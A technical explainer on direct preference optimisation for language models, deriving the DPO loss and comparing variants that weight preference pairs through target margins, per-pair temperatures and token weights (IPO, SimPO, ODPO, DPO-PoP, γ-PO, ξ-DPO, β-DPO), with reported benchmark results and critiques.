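# Weighting preference pairs in direct preference optimisation by similarity, uncertainty and margin

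## How direct preference optimisation works and where a weight can enter

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response a person or another model judged better. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model on the comparisons, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. RLHF requires four models in memory at once, while DPO requires two (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*).

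The standard DPO loss has no term for how much a pair matters, so it applies the same formula whether the rejected response is dangerous or merely clumsy. Many variants give different weights to pairs, or to individual tokens within them.

Developers of open models still use DPO. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on example responses, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. OLMo 3 Instruct was trained in the same sequence, and *Olmo 3* (2025) presents preference training as a way to improve capabilities beyond what fine-tuning alone can achieve. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preference data included 125,000 pairs with a winning response from Qwen3-32B and a losing one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, another 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT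 model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The paper also found that the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the DPO stage. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports post-training with a DPO variant called anchored preference optimisation, and *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO to transfer a teacher model's skills to students with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

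### Scoring a response

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum:

log π(y) = Σₜ log π(yₜ given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

Here π is the model in training and y a response. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of about −139. On its own that number reveals little about quality, since longer responses nearly always get lower values. DPO therefore compares it with the value from a reference model, π₀, which is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Write ρ(y) for the difference:

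ρ(y) = log π(y) − log π₀(y)

At the start of training, ρ is zero for every response, and it becomes positive for any response that training has made more likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this correction for the starting probability, the loss could reward responses that were already likely before training.

To connect scores with preferences DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Suppose each response has a hidden score r, its reward. The model puts the probability that a judge prefers y⁺ to y⁻ at

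P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

### From reward maximisation to a loss

RLHF and DPO start from the same goal. The model should earn a high reward without drifting far from the reference model:

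maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how heavily it is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues derive a trainable loss in three steps.

First, this problem has a known exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

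Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to one. Computing it requires summing over every possible response, which is infeasible.

Second, solve the equation for the reward instead of the model:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z

Third, put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels in the subtraction. What remains depends only on probabilities that the two models can compute. Replacing the ideal model π* with the model in training, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded preference, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

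loss = −log σ(m), with m = β · (ρ(y⁺) − ρ(y⁻))

The quantity β·ρ(y) is the implicit reward of a response, and m is the implicit margin of the pair. No reward model appears anywhere.

The equivalence between rewards and models assumes that a model can set the probability of every response independently, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) therefore treats the implicit rewards that a network can express as a strict subset of all possible reward functions. If a network could match every preference probability exactly, multiplying a pair's loss by a positive weight would not change the best solution, provided the weight was the same whichever response won. Real networks have to trade accuracy on some pairs for accuracy on others, and training stops early, so weights help determine which pairs they fit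 best.

### The weight that DPO already has

Differentiating the loss gives the gradient for one pair:

gradient = −β · σ(−m) · (∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻))

Each training update moves the parameters against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the log-probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing response, with equal coefficients. The factor σ(−m) weights each pair according to how well the model already separates the two responses.

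| Implicit margin m | Built-in weight σ(−m) | State of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | The model ranks the pair against its label |
| 0 | 0.50 | No preference relative to the reference model |
| 2 | 0.12 | The model ranks the pair as labelled |
| 4 | 0.02 | Almost no further push |

Every pair begins at 0.5, because the trained model and the reference model are then identical. The weights spread out as training proceeds, and a pair that the model has learned fades from the update. (Readers who check the derivation in the appendix of Rafailov and colleagues will find the sign inside σ reversed there, which would give the most weight to the pairs already learned. Their main text has it right.)

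Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this factor can make the model degenerate. They tested a baseline called unlikelihood, which raises the log-probability of winning responses and lowers that of losing ones, with an optional coefficient on the lowering. When summarising forum posts, it produced a few sensible words and then repeated "when" over and over. The evidence consists of sample outputs, with no controlled comparison, but the algebra makes the result unsurprising. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they vanish from the bracket in the gradient and survive only inside σ(−m). Removing the weight therefore also removes the reference model, and leaves nothing to stop the update.

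The built-in weight is limited, however, because it depends only on the model's current ranking and the recorded label. If the label is flipped and the model ranks the two responses correctly, m is negative and the pair gets a weight above 0.5, as if it were a hard and valuable example. The weight σ(−m) also does not measure how much better the winning response is. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, call this a key limitation of DPO, because some winning responses are only marginally better, while some losing responses are harmful or misleading.

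### What β does

A smaller β permits larger moves away from the reference model, because β is the weight on the divergence penalty in the original objective. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a book that applies DPO to image-generating models, derives the same effect from the exact solution. As β shrinks, exp(r/β) becomes sharper and the optimal model concentrates on high-reward responses, far from the reference.

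The same conclusion follows from the loss. Since m equals β times the gap in ρ, a smaller β means that the gap must grow larger before the built-in weight fades. For example, the weight falls to 0.12 at m = 2. With β = 0.5, the model reaches that point when the gap is 4, which means that the odds of the winning response against the losing one are about 55 times the reference model's odds. With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the gap must be 20 and the odds nearly 500 million times the reference model's. With β = 0.01, the gap must be 200.

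Some secondary texts reverse the effect of β. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) associates a large β with aggressive movement and a small one with staying close to the reference. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a separate β for each pair, likewise describes smaller values as "tighter anchoring". The confusion probably arises because β has two roles, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes. It multiplies the KL penalty in the objective and scales the margin in the loss. It also multiplies the gradient. At m = 0 a pair with a larger β produces a larger update, so "softer updates" fairly describes a small β at the first step. But with a small β the updates also continue for longer, and that determines where the model ends up.

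An experiment in *GAW-PO* by Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) indicates that a small β does not hold the model close to its starting point. They trained the 7B OLMo 3 model with seven values of β from 0.2 down to 0.002 and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks. Standard DPO did best near 0.02, but its scores fell sharply at smaller values, and at 0.002 it lost almost all of its performance. A model that stayed close to its starting point should have kept most of its performance.

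### Two margins that share a name

Many variants weight pairs "by the margin", which can mean two different things. The implicit margin is the m of the DPO loss. It measures what the model has learned about a pair during training, so it starts at zero and changes with every update. The explicit margin is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model or a rater gives the two responses, and it is usually fixed before training starts.

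*Less is More* (2025) found a weak correlation between implicit and explicit margins. Pairs with high implicit margins had explicit margins across the whole range, including some that were strongly negative. Implicit margins from two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, did correlate strongly with each other. So implicit margins are not just noise, but because the two models are related, the correlation may reflect something other than quality.

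*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) compares DPO with a linear reward head on preference pairs with random labels. DPO drove the training loss close to zero, while the reward head's loss stayed near that of random guessing. A model can therefore have a large implicit margin late in training simply because it has memorised the label, which is one reason to treat the margin with caution.

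The distinction matters in practice because two common rules for choosing pairs can conflict: one favours a large explicit margin and the other a small implicit margin. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) gives an example of a pair with two large margins, which is rated high under the first rule and low under the second. The ratings are reversed for a pair with two small margins. The paper proposes using the disparity between the margins instead, because the model has little left to learn from a pair once its preference matches the external score.

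### Five places for a weight

Variants of DPO modify the loss at five points. In the table, g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the winning and losing responses, and s is σ(−u), where u is the argument of the sigmoid σ in each variant.

| Where the change enters | Loss for one pair | Gradient for one pair |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier c on the pair's loss | −c · log σ(m) | −c · β · s · (g⁺ − g⁻) |
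| Target margin γ inside the sigmoid | −log σ(m − γ) | −β · s · (g⁺ − g⁻) |
| Separate βᵢ for each pair or batch | −log σ(βᵢ · (ρ(y⁺) − ρ(y⁻))) | −βᵢ · s · (g⁺ − g⁻) |
| Coefficient λ on the losing half | −log σ(β · (ρ(y⁺) − λ · ρ(y⁻))) | −β · s · (g⁺ − λ · g⁻) |
| Weights wₜ on single tokens, here of the losing response | −log σ(β · (ρ(y⁺) − Σₜ wₜ · ρₜ(y⁻))) | −β · s · (g⁺ − Σₜ wₜ · gₜ⁻) |

A multiplier, a target margin and a separate β all leave the bracket g⁺ − g⁻ unchanged, so they affect the size of a pair's update but not its direction. A coefficient on the losing half and weights on tokens do change the direction. This matters for likelihood displacement, in which the winning response itself loses probability during training. If the direction of a pair's update causes that decline, a smaller step in the same direction only slows it.

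The simplest way to weight a preference pair is to multiply its loss by a number. In OPTune, one of the methods in the survey by Xiao and colleagues, that number grows with the explicit margin. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) also sets its weights from the explicit margin, but gives more weight to close pairs and less to easy ones.

A target margin γ keeps a pair's weight above 0.5 until the winning response's lead, m, reaches γ. With γ = 2, a pair at m = 0 has a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.5. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes several earlier methods in a common form with a target margin.

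Changing β pair by pair is harder to reason about, because a larger βᵢ makes the pair's gradient larger early in training but also makes it shrink sooner. Methods conflict here too. β-DPO raises β for batches with a large implicit margin. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which introduces ε-DPO, finds that ε-DPO strengthens the signal from pairs that confuse the model, while β-DPO weakens it.

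*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the balance between the two halves of each method's update with one coefficient on the winning gradient and another on the losing gradient. In DPO the ratio of the first to the second is 1. In SimPO, a variant that divides each log-probability by the response's length, the ratio is the losing response's length divided by the winning one's, so its length correction also shifts the balance between the halves. A ratio other than 1 weakens the theoretical justification, because the constant Z cancels only when both halves carry the same coefficient, and a loss with λ below 1 is no longer the Bradley–Terry likelihood that the derivation produced.

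Token weights give up the same guarantee but can penalise some tokens more than others. A losing response to an arithmetic problem may contain one wrong operand among many correct steps, and standard DPO lowers the probability of the correct steps as well as the error. Dutulescu and colleagues give each token in the losing response a weight between 0 and 1, so that none receives a larger penalty than under standard DPO, and they do not reweight the winning response.

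## Requiring a minimum gap between the two responses

Standard DPO sets no target for the gap m between the winning and losing responses. Its loss keeps falling as m grows, but more and more slowly. Several variants subtract a target margin γ from m inside the sigmoid, which changes the pair weight from σ(−m) to σ(γ − m). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives a weight of this form for SimPO, one such variant.

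Partway through training, a wide pair might have an implicit margin of 2 and a close pair an implicit margin of 0.2.

| Target for the wide pair | Target for the close pair | Weight of the wide pair | Weight of the close pair | Close weight ÷ wide weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard DPO) | 0 (standard DPO) | 0.12 | 0.45 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
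| 2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

A uniform target of 1 more than doubles the wide pair's weight but raises the close pair's by only about half, so the ratio between them shrinks. Giving the wide pair a higher target than the close one shrinks the ratio further, but the close pair still counts more until the targets differ by as much as the margins do, here 1.8. Methods that scale the loss differ on whether close pairs should get this extra weight.

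At the first step of DPO training, however, every implicit margin is zero, so a target of 1.5 gives a weight of 0.82 and a target of 0.5 gives 0.62. Targets that grow with the explicit margin therefore give clear-cut pairs more weight at the start, but this advantage fades as the model learns those pairs.

### One target for every pair: IPO

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 because of how DPO handles preferences that look certain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins 90% of comparisons leads by 2.2 in reward, one that wins 99% leads by 4.6, and one that always wins has an infinite lead. Preference datasets usually hold a single label per pair, so every preference looks certain and no finite margin minimises the DPO loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that, according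 to IPO's proponents, DPO then overfits the labels, which weakens the effect of the KL penalty.

IPO replaces the reward with the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the objective as

maximise E[P(y beats y′)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y comes from the model in training, y′ comes from a fixed source of responses, and τ plays the role of β. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) takes the reference model as the fixed source. As with DPO, the exact solution leads to a loss that needs no reward model:

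loss = (ρ(y⁺) − ρ(y⁻) − 1/(2τ))²

If m is τ times the gap in ρ, this loss reaches its minimum at m = 1/2 for every pair. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO*, this uniform target amplifies the signal from pairs whose true margin is below 1/2 and dampens the signal from pairs whose true margin is above it.

IPO's target is stricter than a target inside a sigmoid. The pair weight is proportional to 1/2 − m, so it is zero at the target and negative beyond it, where the update pushes the two responses back together. With τ = 0.1, the gap in ρ settles at 5, which makes the odds of the winning response about 148 times those under the reference model. DPO with β = 0.1 keeps pushing the responses apart far beyond that gap. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites an experiment on a synthetic bandit (a toy problem of choosing among fixed options) in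 which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

*Preference as Reward* points out that IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both can still drift far from the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a pair can reach zero loss and remain in the wrong order, because the target is relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the losing response a log-probability 8 higher than the winning one's. With τ = 0.1, IPO's loss reaches zero once training has narrowed the gap from 8 to 3, when the losing response is still more likely.

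IPO has often scored below DPO. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared the two on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own. IPO trailed DPO in all four of their settings on the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. With a Mistral 7B base model, for example, IPO scored 11.8% and DPO 15.1%. But *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* reports a higher score for IPO than for DPO with Mistral-Instruct, 24.0% against 22.5%.

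### A fixed target on average log-probabilities: SimPO

Meng and colleagues kept DPO's sigmoid but changed what goes into it. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) scores a response by its average log-probability per token and drops the reference model:

loss = −log σ(β · log π(y⁺)/|y⁺| − β · log π(y⁻)/|y⁻| − γ)

|y| is the number of tokens in a response. They recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the winning response reaches the target when its tokens are, in geometric average, about 1.65 times as probable as the losing response's.

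Without a reference model, a pair's margin at the start of training is the starting model's gap between the two responses, rather than zero. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an algebraic identity to explain the role of γ. If DPO used average log-probabilities, its reference terms would amount to a separate target for each pair, equal to β times the reference model's gap. SimPO replaces these targets with a single constant, γ.

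SimPO beat DPO in all four settings, with length-controlled win rates of 21.5% against 15.1% on the Mistral base model and 44.7% against 40.3% on Llama-3-Instruct. Meng and colleagues then removed each component in turn on the two Mistral models:

| Version | Mistral base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

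The target margin accounts for 4.7 points on the base model but only 1.2 on the instruction-tuned one. Length normalisation matters more on both, so SimPO's lead over DPO is weak evidence of how much a target margin helps by itself.

As γ increased, the win rate rose and then fell, even though the model ranked a growing share of held-out pairs correctly. Larger values of γ also lowered the average log-probability of the winning responses. Meng and colleagues suggest a trade-off between separating the two responses in each pair and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated.

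Fan and colleagues report that the best γ can depend on the data. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with SimPO, and lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49% on pairs with small reward gaps but left it almost unchanged, at 31% and 30%, on pairs with large gaps. They attribute the difference to the reward gaps, but they also used β = 2 for the small-gap pairs and β = 10 for the large-gap pairs. At γ = 6, the target gap in average log-probability was therefore 3 for the small-gap pairs and only 0.6 for the large-gap pairs, so the difference in results could come from the data, β or both.

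### A target that grows with the score difference: ODPO

A uniform target ignores how much better the winning response is. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, proposed ODPO, which sets the target from the explicit margin:

loss = −log σ(m − Δ), with Δ = α · f(score(y⁺) − score(y⁻))

The function f is increasing, α sets the strength of the offset, and α = 0 gives standard DPO. The justification for the offset comes from reading the Bradley–Terry model as a comparison of noisy rewards. If independent Gumbel noise is added to each response's implicit reward, the winning response has the higher noisy reward with probability σ(m), the usual Bradley–Terry formula. Its noisy reward is higher by more than Δ with probability σ(m − Δ), which ODPO maximises instead.

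In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set α = 1 and used the logarithm for f. The target is therefore negative whenever the score difference d is below 1, which the word "offset" obscures. Substituting Δ = log d gives a pair weight of d/(d + eᵐ), which equals d/(1 + d) at the start of training. A pair with a difference of 0.01 starts with a weight of 0.01 instead of DPO's 0.5, so ODPO gives near-ties almost no weight. A pair with a difference of 2 starts at 0.67.

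In their sentiment task, responses of the same sentiment differ by at most about half a point and responses of opposite sentiment by between one and two, so only pairs with opposite sentiments get a positive target. With the seven-point human ratings used for summaries, the smallest difference is one point, and no target is negative.

In the sentiment experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT2-Large to write positive film reviews. They varied β, plotted the probability of positive sentiment against the KL divergence from the starting model, and calculated what share of the best trade-offs came from each method. With 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs, ODPO produced 100%, 66% and 100% of them. In a second experiment, they tried to reduce toxic output from a 2.7-billion-parameter model. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost by half. With 10,000 pairs,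 DPO did nearly as well as ODPO, which produced 57% of the best trade-offs.

Taking the logarithm of the difference also helped. In the film-review task, models trained with it reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while models trained with the unscaled difference needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward.

The evidence from summarisation is weaker. GPT-4 compared ODPO's summaries with DPO's on 100 test prompts at each of five sampling temperatures, and ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. The standard error with 100 prompts is about five percentage points, so only the 62% is clearly above chance.

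### Targets from comparing preferences: DPO-PoP

ODPO needs numerical scores, and annotators who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent ratings. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask a simpler question. An annotator sees two preference pairs and says in which one the winning response is further ahead. The weaker pair's implicit margin then serves as the target for the stronger pair:

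loss = −log σ(m(stronger) − clip(m̂(weaker)))

Clipping keeps the target between zero and a fixed maximum, because unbounded targets made training unstable. The hat marks a slowly updated copy of the model, which stops the targets from changing too quickly. The weaker pair receives no gradient from the comparison, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing that pair. Training takes 1.24 times as long as standard DPO for the same number of steps.

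Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by language models, and repeated each run with six random seeds. They used a reward model, UltraRM, to compare the outputs with those of standard DPO. The baselines included a fixed target of 1 and a target equal to the raw score difference, which is equivalent to ODPO without the logarithm.

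| Target margin | Win rate over standard DPO (UltraRM) | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard DPO) | – | 11.7 ± 0.7% |
| Fixed at 1 | 54.9 ± 0.3% | 11.7 ± 1.0% |
| Score difference | 61.3 ± 1.2% | 12.4 ± 0.7% |
| DPO-PoP, random pairing | 62.4 ± 1.1% | 14.2 ± 1.1% |

This is a cleaner test of target margins than SimPO's, because the losses in the first three rows differ only in the target. A fixed target helped a little by one measure and not at all by the other. Targets that varied with the score difference helped more. DPO-PoP matched them without using scores during training, but its comparison labels in this experiment came from the same scores.

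A second experiment used GPT-4.1 to annotate 5,000 preferences. Its answers matched the score ordering 75.4% of the time. DPO-PoP won 62.2% of comparisons with standard DPO, against 56.9% for score-based targets. Its lead on AlpacaEval 2, 11.1% to 10.4%, was well within the margin of error.

DPO-PoP also changes which pairs the model trains on. It matches preference pairs at random, and only the pair with the stronger preference receives a gradient, so the model trains more often on pairs with strong preferences. The method's gain therefore can't be credited to its target margin alone.

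An alternative sampling scheme, which represented every preference equally, confirms that sampling matters. It raised accuracy at ranking test pairs from 71% to 80%, but its outputs won only 57.8% of comparisons. When Chittepu and colleagues replaced the labels with uninformative ones, the scheme's ranking accuracy rose slightly, so they concluded that the accuracy gain may come mainly from the sampling. The win rates of both versions fell, however, so the original labels contributed something to output quality.

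### Targets from the model's own margins: γ-PO

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* introduces γ-PO, which needs neither scores nor extra annotation during training. It sets each pair's target from the pair's current implicit margin. The method keeps a queue of recent margins, and at each step it solves a small optimisation problem over n = 256 of them:

minimise the average of −log σ(mᵢ − γᵢ), plus κ · KL(p ‖ uniform), where γᵢ = n · pᵢ · γ₀

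Here pᵢ is a pair's share of the total target, γ₀ is the average target, and κ (τ in the paper) sets the strength of the KL penalty. Lowering any target reduces the first term, most of all for pairs with small or negative margins. Since the shares must add up to one, lowering the targets for those pairs raises them for pairs with large margins. The KL penalty pulls all the targets back towards γ₀. The model then trains on −log σ(mᵢ − γᵢ) with the targets held fixed. The SimPO version, γ-SimPO, adds 0.5% to the training time.

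The paper describes this as prioritising high-confidence pairs and suppressing ambiguous ones. That overstates the effect, because in the two-pair example, with targets of 1.5 and 0.5, the close pair still has the larger weight.

The actual targets may differ much less than in that example. According to the gradient in the paper's appendix, the largest target in a batch is at most exp(γ₀/κ) times the smallest. The paper lists γ₀ = 0.3 and κ = 3 for Qwen2.5, so the largest target can be only about 11% above the smallest. For the other three models, the limit is 4% or less. If the listed γ₀ is a multiple of β, the largest target for Qwen2.5 can be up to 2.7 times the smallest.

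The experiments covered four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model generated five responses per prompt, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed the pair.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: SimPO → γ-SimPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO → γ-SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.3% → 55.4% | 31.5% → 37.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.3% → 31.2% | 20.7% → 22.9% |
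| Gemma 2 9B | 70.9% → 72.0% | 55.3% → 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3% → 39.0% | 59.0% → 64.8% |

The paper's text gives Qwen2.5's starting point on AlpacaEval 2 as 34.1%, but in the results table that score belongs to a label-smoothed version of DPO. SimPO scored 33.3%, so the gain is 5.7 points. Another modification of SimPO in the same comparison reached 38.8% without a separate target for each pair, so most of that gain did not require one. The other three gains on AlpacaEval 2 are between 1.1 and 1.9 points, with standard errors of about 1.4 to 1.5. The gains on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult, mostly technical queries, are larger and more convincing.

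A test with flipped labels offers little support for the claim of robustness. The researchers reversed 10% and then 20% of the labels for Mistral and averaged three benchmark scores. γ-SimPO fell from 29.0 to 26.3 and then 24.7, while SimPO fell from 26.9 to 24.9 and then 23.1. γ-SimPO stayed ahead throughout, but noise lowered its score slightly more than SimPO's.

### Is a dynamic target the same as label smoothing?

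The paper also argues that γ-PO performs a kind of label smoothing, a technique that treats each label as wrong with some probability ε. The smoothed loss mixes the losses for both possible labels:

(1 − ε) · [−log σ(m − γ₀)] + ε · [−log σ(−m − γ₀)]

The theorem sets this equal to γ-PO's loss for one pair and solves for ε. With δ = γᵢ − γ₀, the change in the pair's target, the result is

ε ≈ δ · σ(γ₀ − m) / [log(1 + e^(γ₀+m)) − log(1 + e^(γ₀−m))]

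The paper concludes that ambiguous pairs receive more smoothing than clear pairs. The approximation requires |δ| to be much smaller than |m|. This is hardest to satisfy for close pairs, where m is near zero, and those pairs are also the most common. In the paper's measurement on Mistral, 80% of margins lay between −0.37 and 0.84.

A bigger problem is that ε can have the wrong sign. For a close pair that the model ranks correctly, m is positive and γ-PO lowers the target, so δ is negative. The denominator is positive, so ε is negative, but ε is meant to be the probability that a label is wrong. This happens because lowering the target reduces the loss, while smoothing the label of a correctly ranked pair increases it.

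Matching the gradients gives a more sensible result, because training depends on gradients, not on the value of the loss. In the two-pair example, lowering the close pair's target from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect on its update as smoothing with ε = 0.08. Raising the wide pair's target from 1 to 1.5 would require ε = −0.09, which smoothing cannot provide. The equivalence therefore holds for correctly ranked pairs whose targets fall, but not for those whose targets rise.

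### A target on a relative scale: ξ-DPO

Fan and colleagues proposed ξ-DPO in May 2026 to make the target easier to choose. In SimPO, the meaning of γ depends on β and on the typical gaps in the dataset. ξ-DPO divides the gap by the size of the two scores, which cancels β. With a⁺ and a⁻ for the average log-probabilities of the winning and losing responses,

loss = LeakyReLU(ξ − r)², with r = (a⁺ − a⁻) / |a⁺ + a⁻|

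The ratio r always lies between −1 and 1. A target of ξ = 0.35 means the losing response's average log-probability should be about twice as far below zero as the winning one's, and ξ = 0.9 means it should be 19 times as far. During training the denominator is treated as a constant, so it changes the size of a pair's update but not its direction.

The squared loss resembles IPO's, but LeakyReLU almost removes IPO's pull back towards the target. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, so a pair that has passed the target has almost no further influence. Fan and colleagues tested the effect of LeakyReLU on a Llama 3 model that scored 24.0% on AlpacaEval 2 before preference training. The score rose to 57.5% with LeakyReLU and fell to 21.7% without it.

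Fan and colleagues choose ξ from the distribution of r in the starting model. They take the 95th percentile for data labelled by a strong reward model ("low-gap" data) and the 99.9th for data labelled by a weaker one ("high-gap" data). ξ-DPO beat SimPO on all four of their model and dataset combinations, by 1.9 to 3.3 points of length-controlled win rate. It also beat AlphaDPO, a SimPO variant that adapts the margin using a reference model, on three of the four. On translating questions into database queries, a task with checkable answers, ξ-DPO scored only slightly higher than SimPO, with 69.0% against 68.7%.

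The method replaces two settings with one, but a poor choice can lower the score sharply. Moving from the 95th to the 90th percentile on the low-gap Llama data lowered the score only from 57.5% to 56.4%, but the 99.9th percentile cut it to 19.2% and produced repetitive text. On the high-gap Mistral data, the 95th percentile gave 29.3% instead of 33.2%, slightly less than SimPO.

A user therefore has to classify the dataset correctly, but the measured gaps do not reliably show which class it belongs to. The Mistral data counts as high-gap because a weaker reward model labelled it, yet its ratios had the narrowest 5th-to-95th percentile range of the four datasets.

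## Scaling the loss or the temperature by the margin

A pair's margin can also set the temperature β, as in β-DPO, or a multiplier on the loss, as in MADPO. The papers behind both methods recommend learning more from close pairs. Most studies that use the margin to choose training data recommend dropping close pairs instead.

### One temperature for each batch: β-DPO

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) first tested DPO on two versions of Anthropic's HH dataset, which has about 170,000 dialogues in which people chose the better of two responses. The "low-gap" version was the original data, and the "high-gap" version replaced every losing response with the output of a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from about 42% to 33% on the low-gap data, but raised it on the high-gap data. They concluded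 that β should be larger when the gap between the two responses is larger.

Their rule computes a new β for every batch:

β_batch = β₀ · [1 + k · (M̄ − M₀)]

M̄ is the batch's mean implicit margin, calculated with the default β₀ = 0.1. M₀ is a running average of earlier batch means, and k sets the strength of the adjustment. The best values of k were between 0.6 and 1. With k = 0.6, β is 0.16 for a batch whose mean margin is 1 above the running average, and 0.04 for a batch whose mean margin is 1 below it.

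The effect of a larger β on the gradient depends on the stage of training, so this does not simply give close pairs more influence. The table gives the gradient factor β · σ(−m) for a pair at its batch's mean, with k = 0.6.

| Stage | M₀ | M̄ | β_batch | Factor with β fixed at 0.1 | Factor with β-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | −0.5 | 0.07 | 0.062 | 0.041 |
| Early | 0 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.038 | 0.045 |
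| Late | 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| Late | 2 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The rule favours the higher-margin batch early in training and the lower-margin batch later. The lower-margin batch's factor then rises from about 6 to about 12 times the other batch's.

β-DPO also filters each batch before computing β. It keeps 80% of the pairs, drawn at random with probabilities that follow a bell curve centred on M₀. A pair two standard deviations from the centre has about 14% of the central density, and a pair three standard deviations away has 1%. Wu and colleagues argue that pairs with very large margins have little left to teach, while very negative margins suggest wrong labels.

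GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the winning responses in the HH test data:

| Method | 410M model | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 42.8% | 51.5% |
| DPO with dynamic β | 27.2% | 43.5% | 55.2% |
| β-DPO (dynamic β and filtering) | 30.2% | 48.7% | 57.1% |

Filtering alone raised the smallest model's win rate to 29.0%, so it contributed more there than the dynamic β. For the largest model, filtering alone gave a win rate of 53.4%, and the dynamic β contributed more.

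### How β can become negative

The rule sets no lower limit on β. If M̄ falls more than 1/k below M₀, β becomes negative, and the loss trains the model to prefer the losing response. *Margin Adaptive DPO* names this as one of β-DPO's main weaknesses.

Averaging over a batch makes a negative β unlikely. Suppose k = 0.6 and individual margins have a standard deviation of 2. If each pair had its own β, about a fifth of the βs would be negative, because those pairs' margins would be more than 1.67 below the average. For a batch's shared β to be negative, the mean margin of the 51 pairs that remain from a batch of 64 would have to be that far below the average, which is about six standard deviations of the mean.

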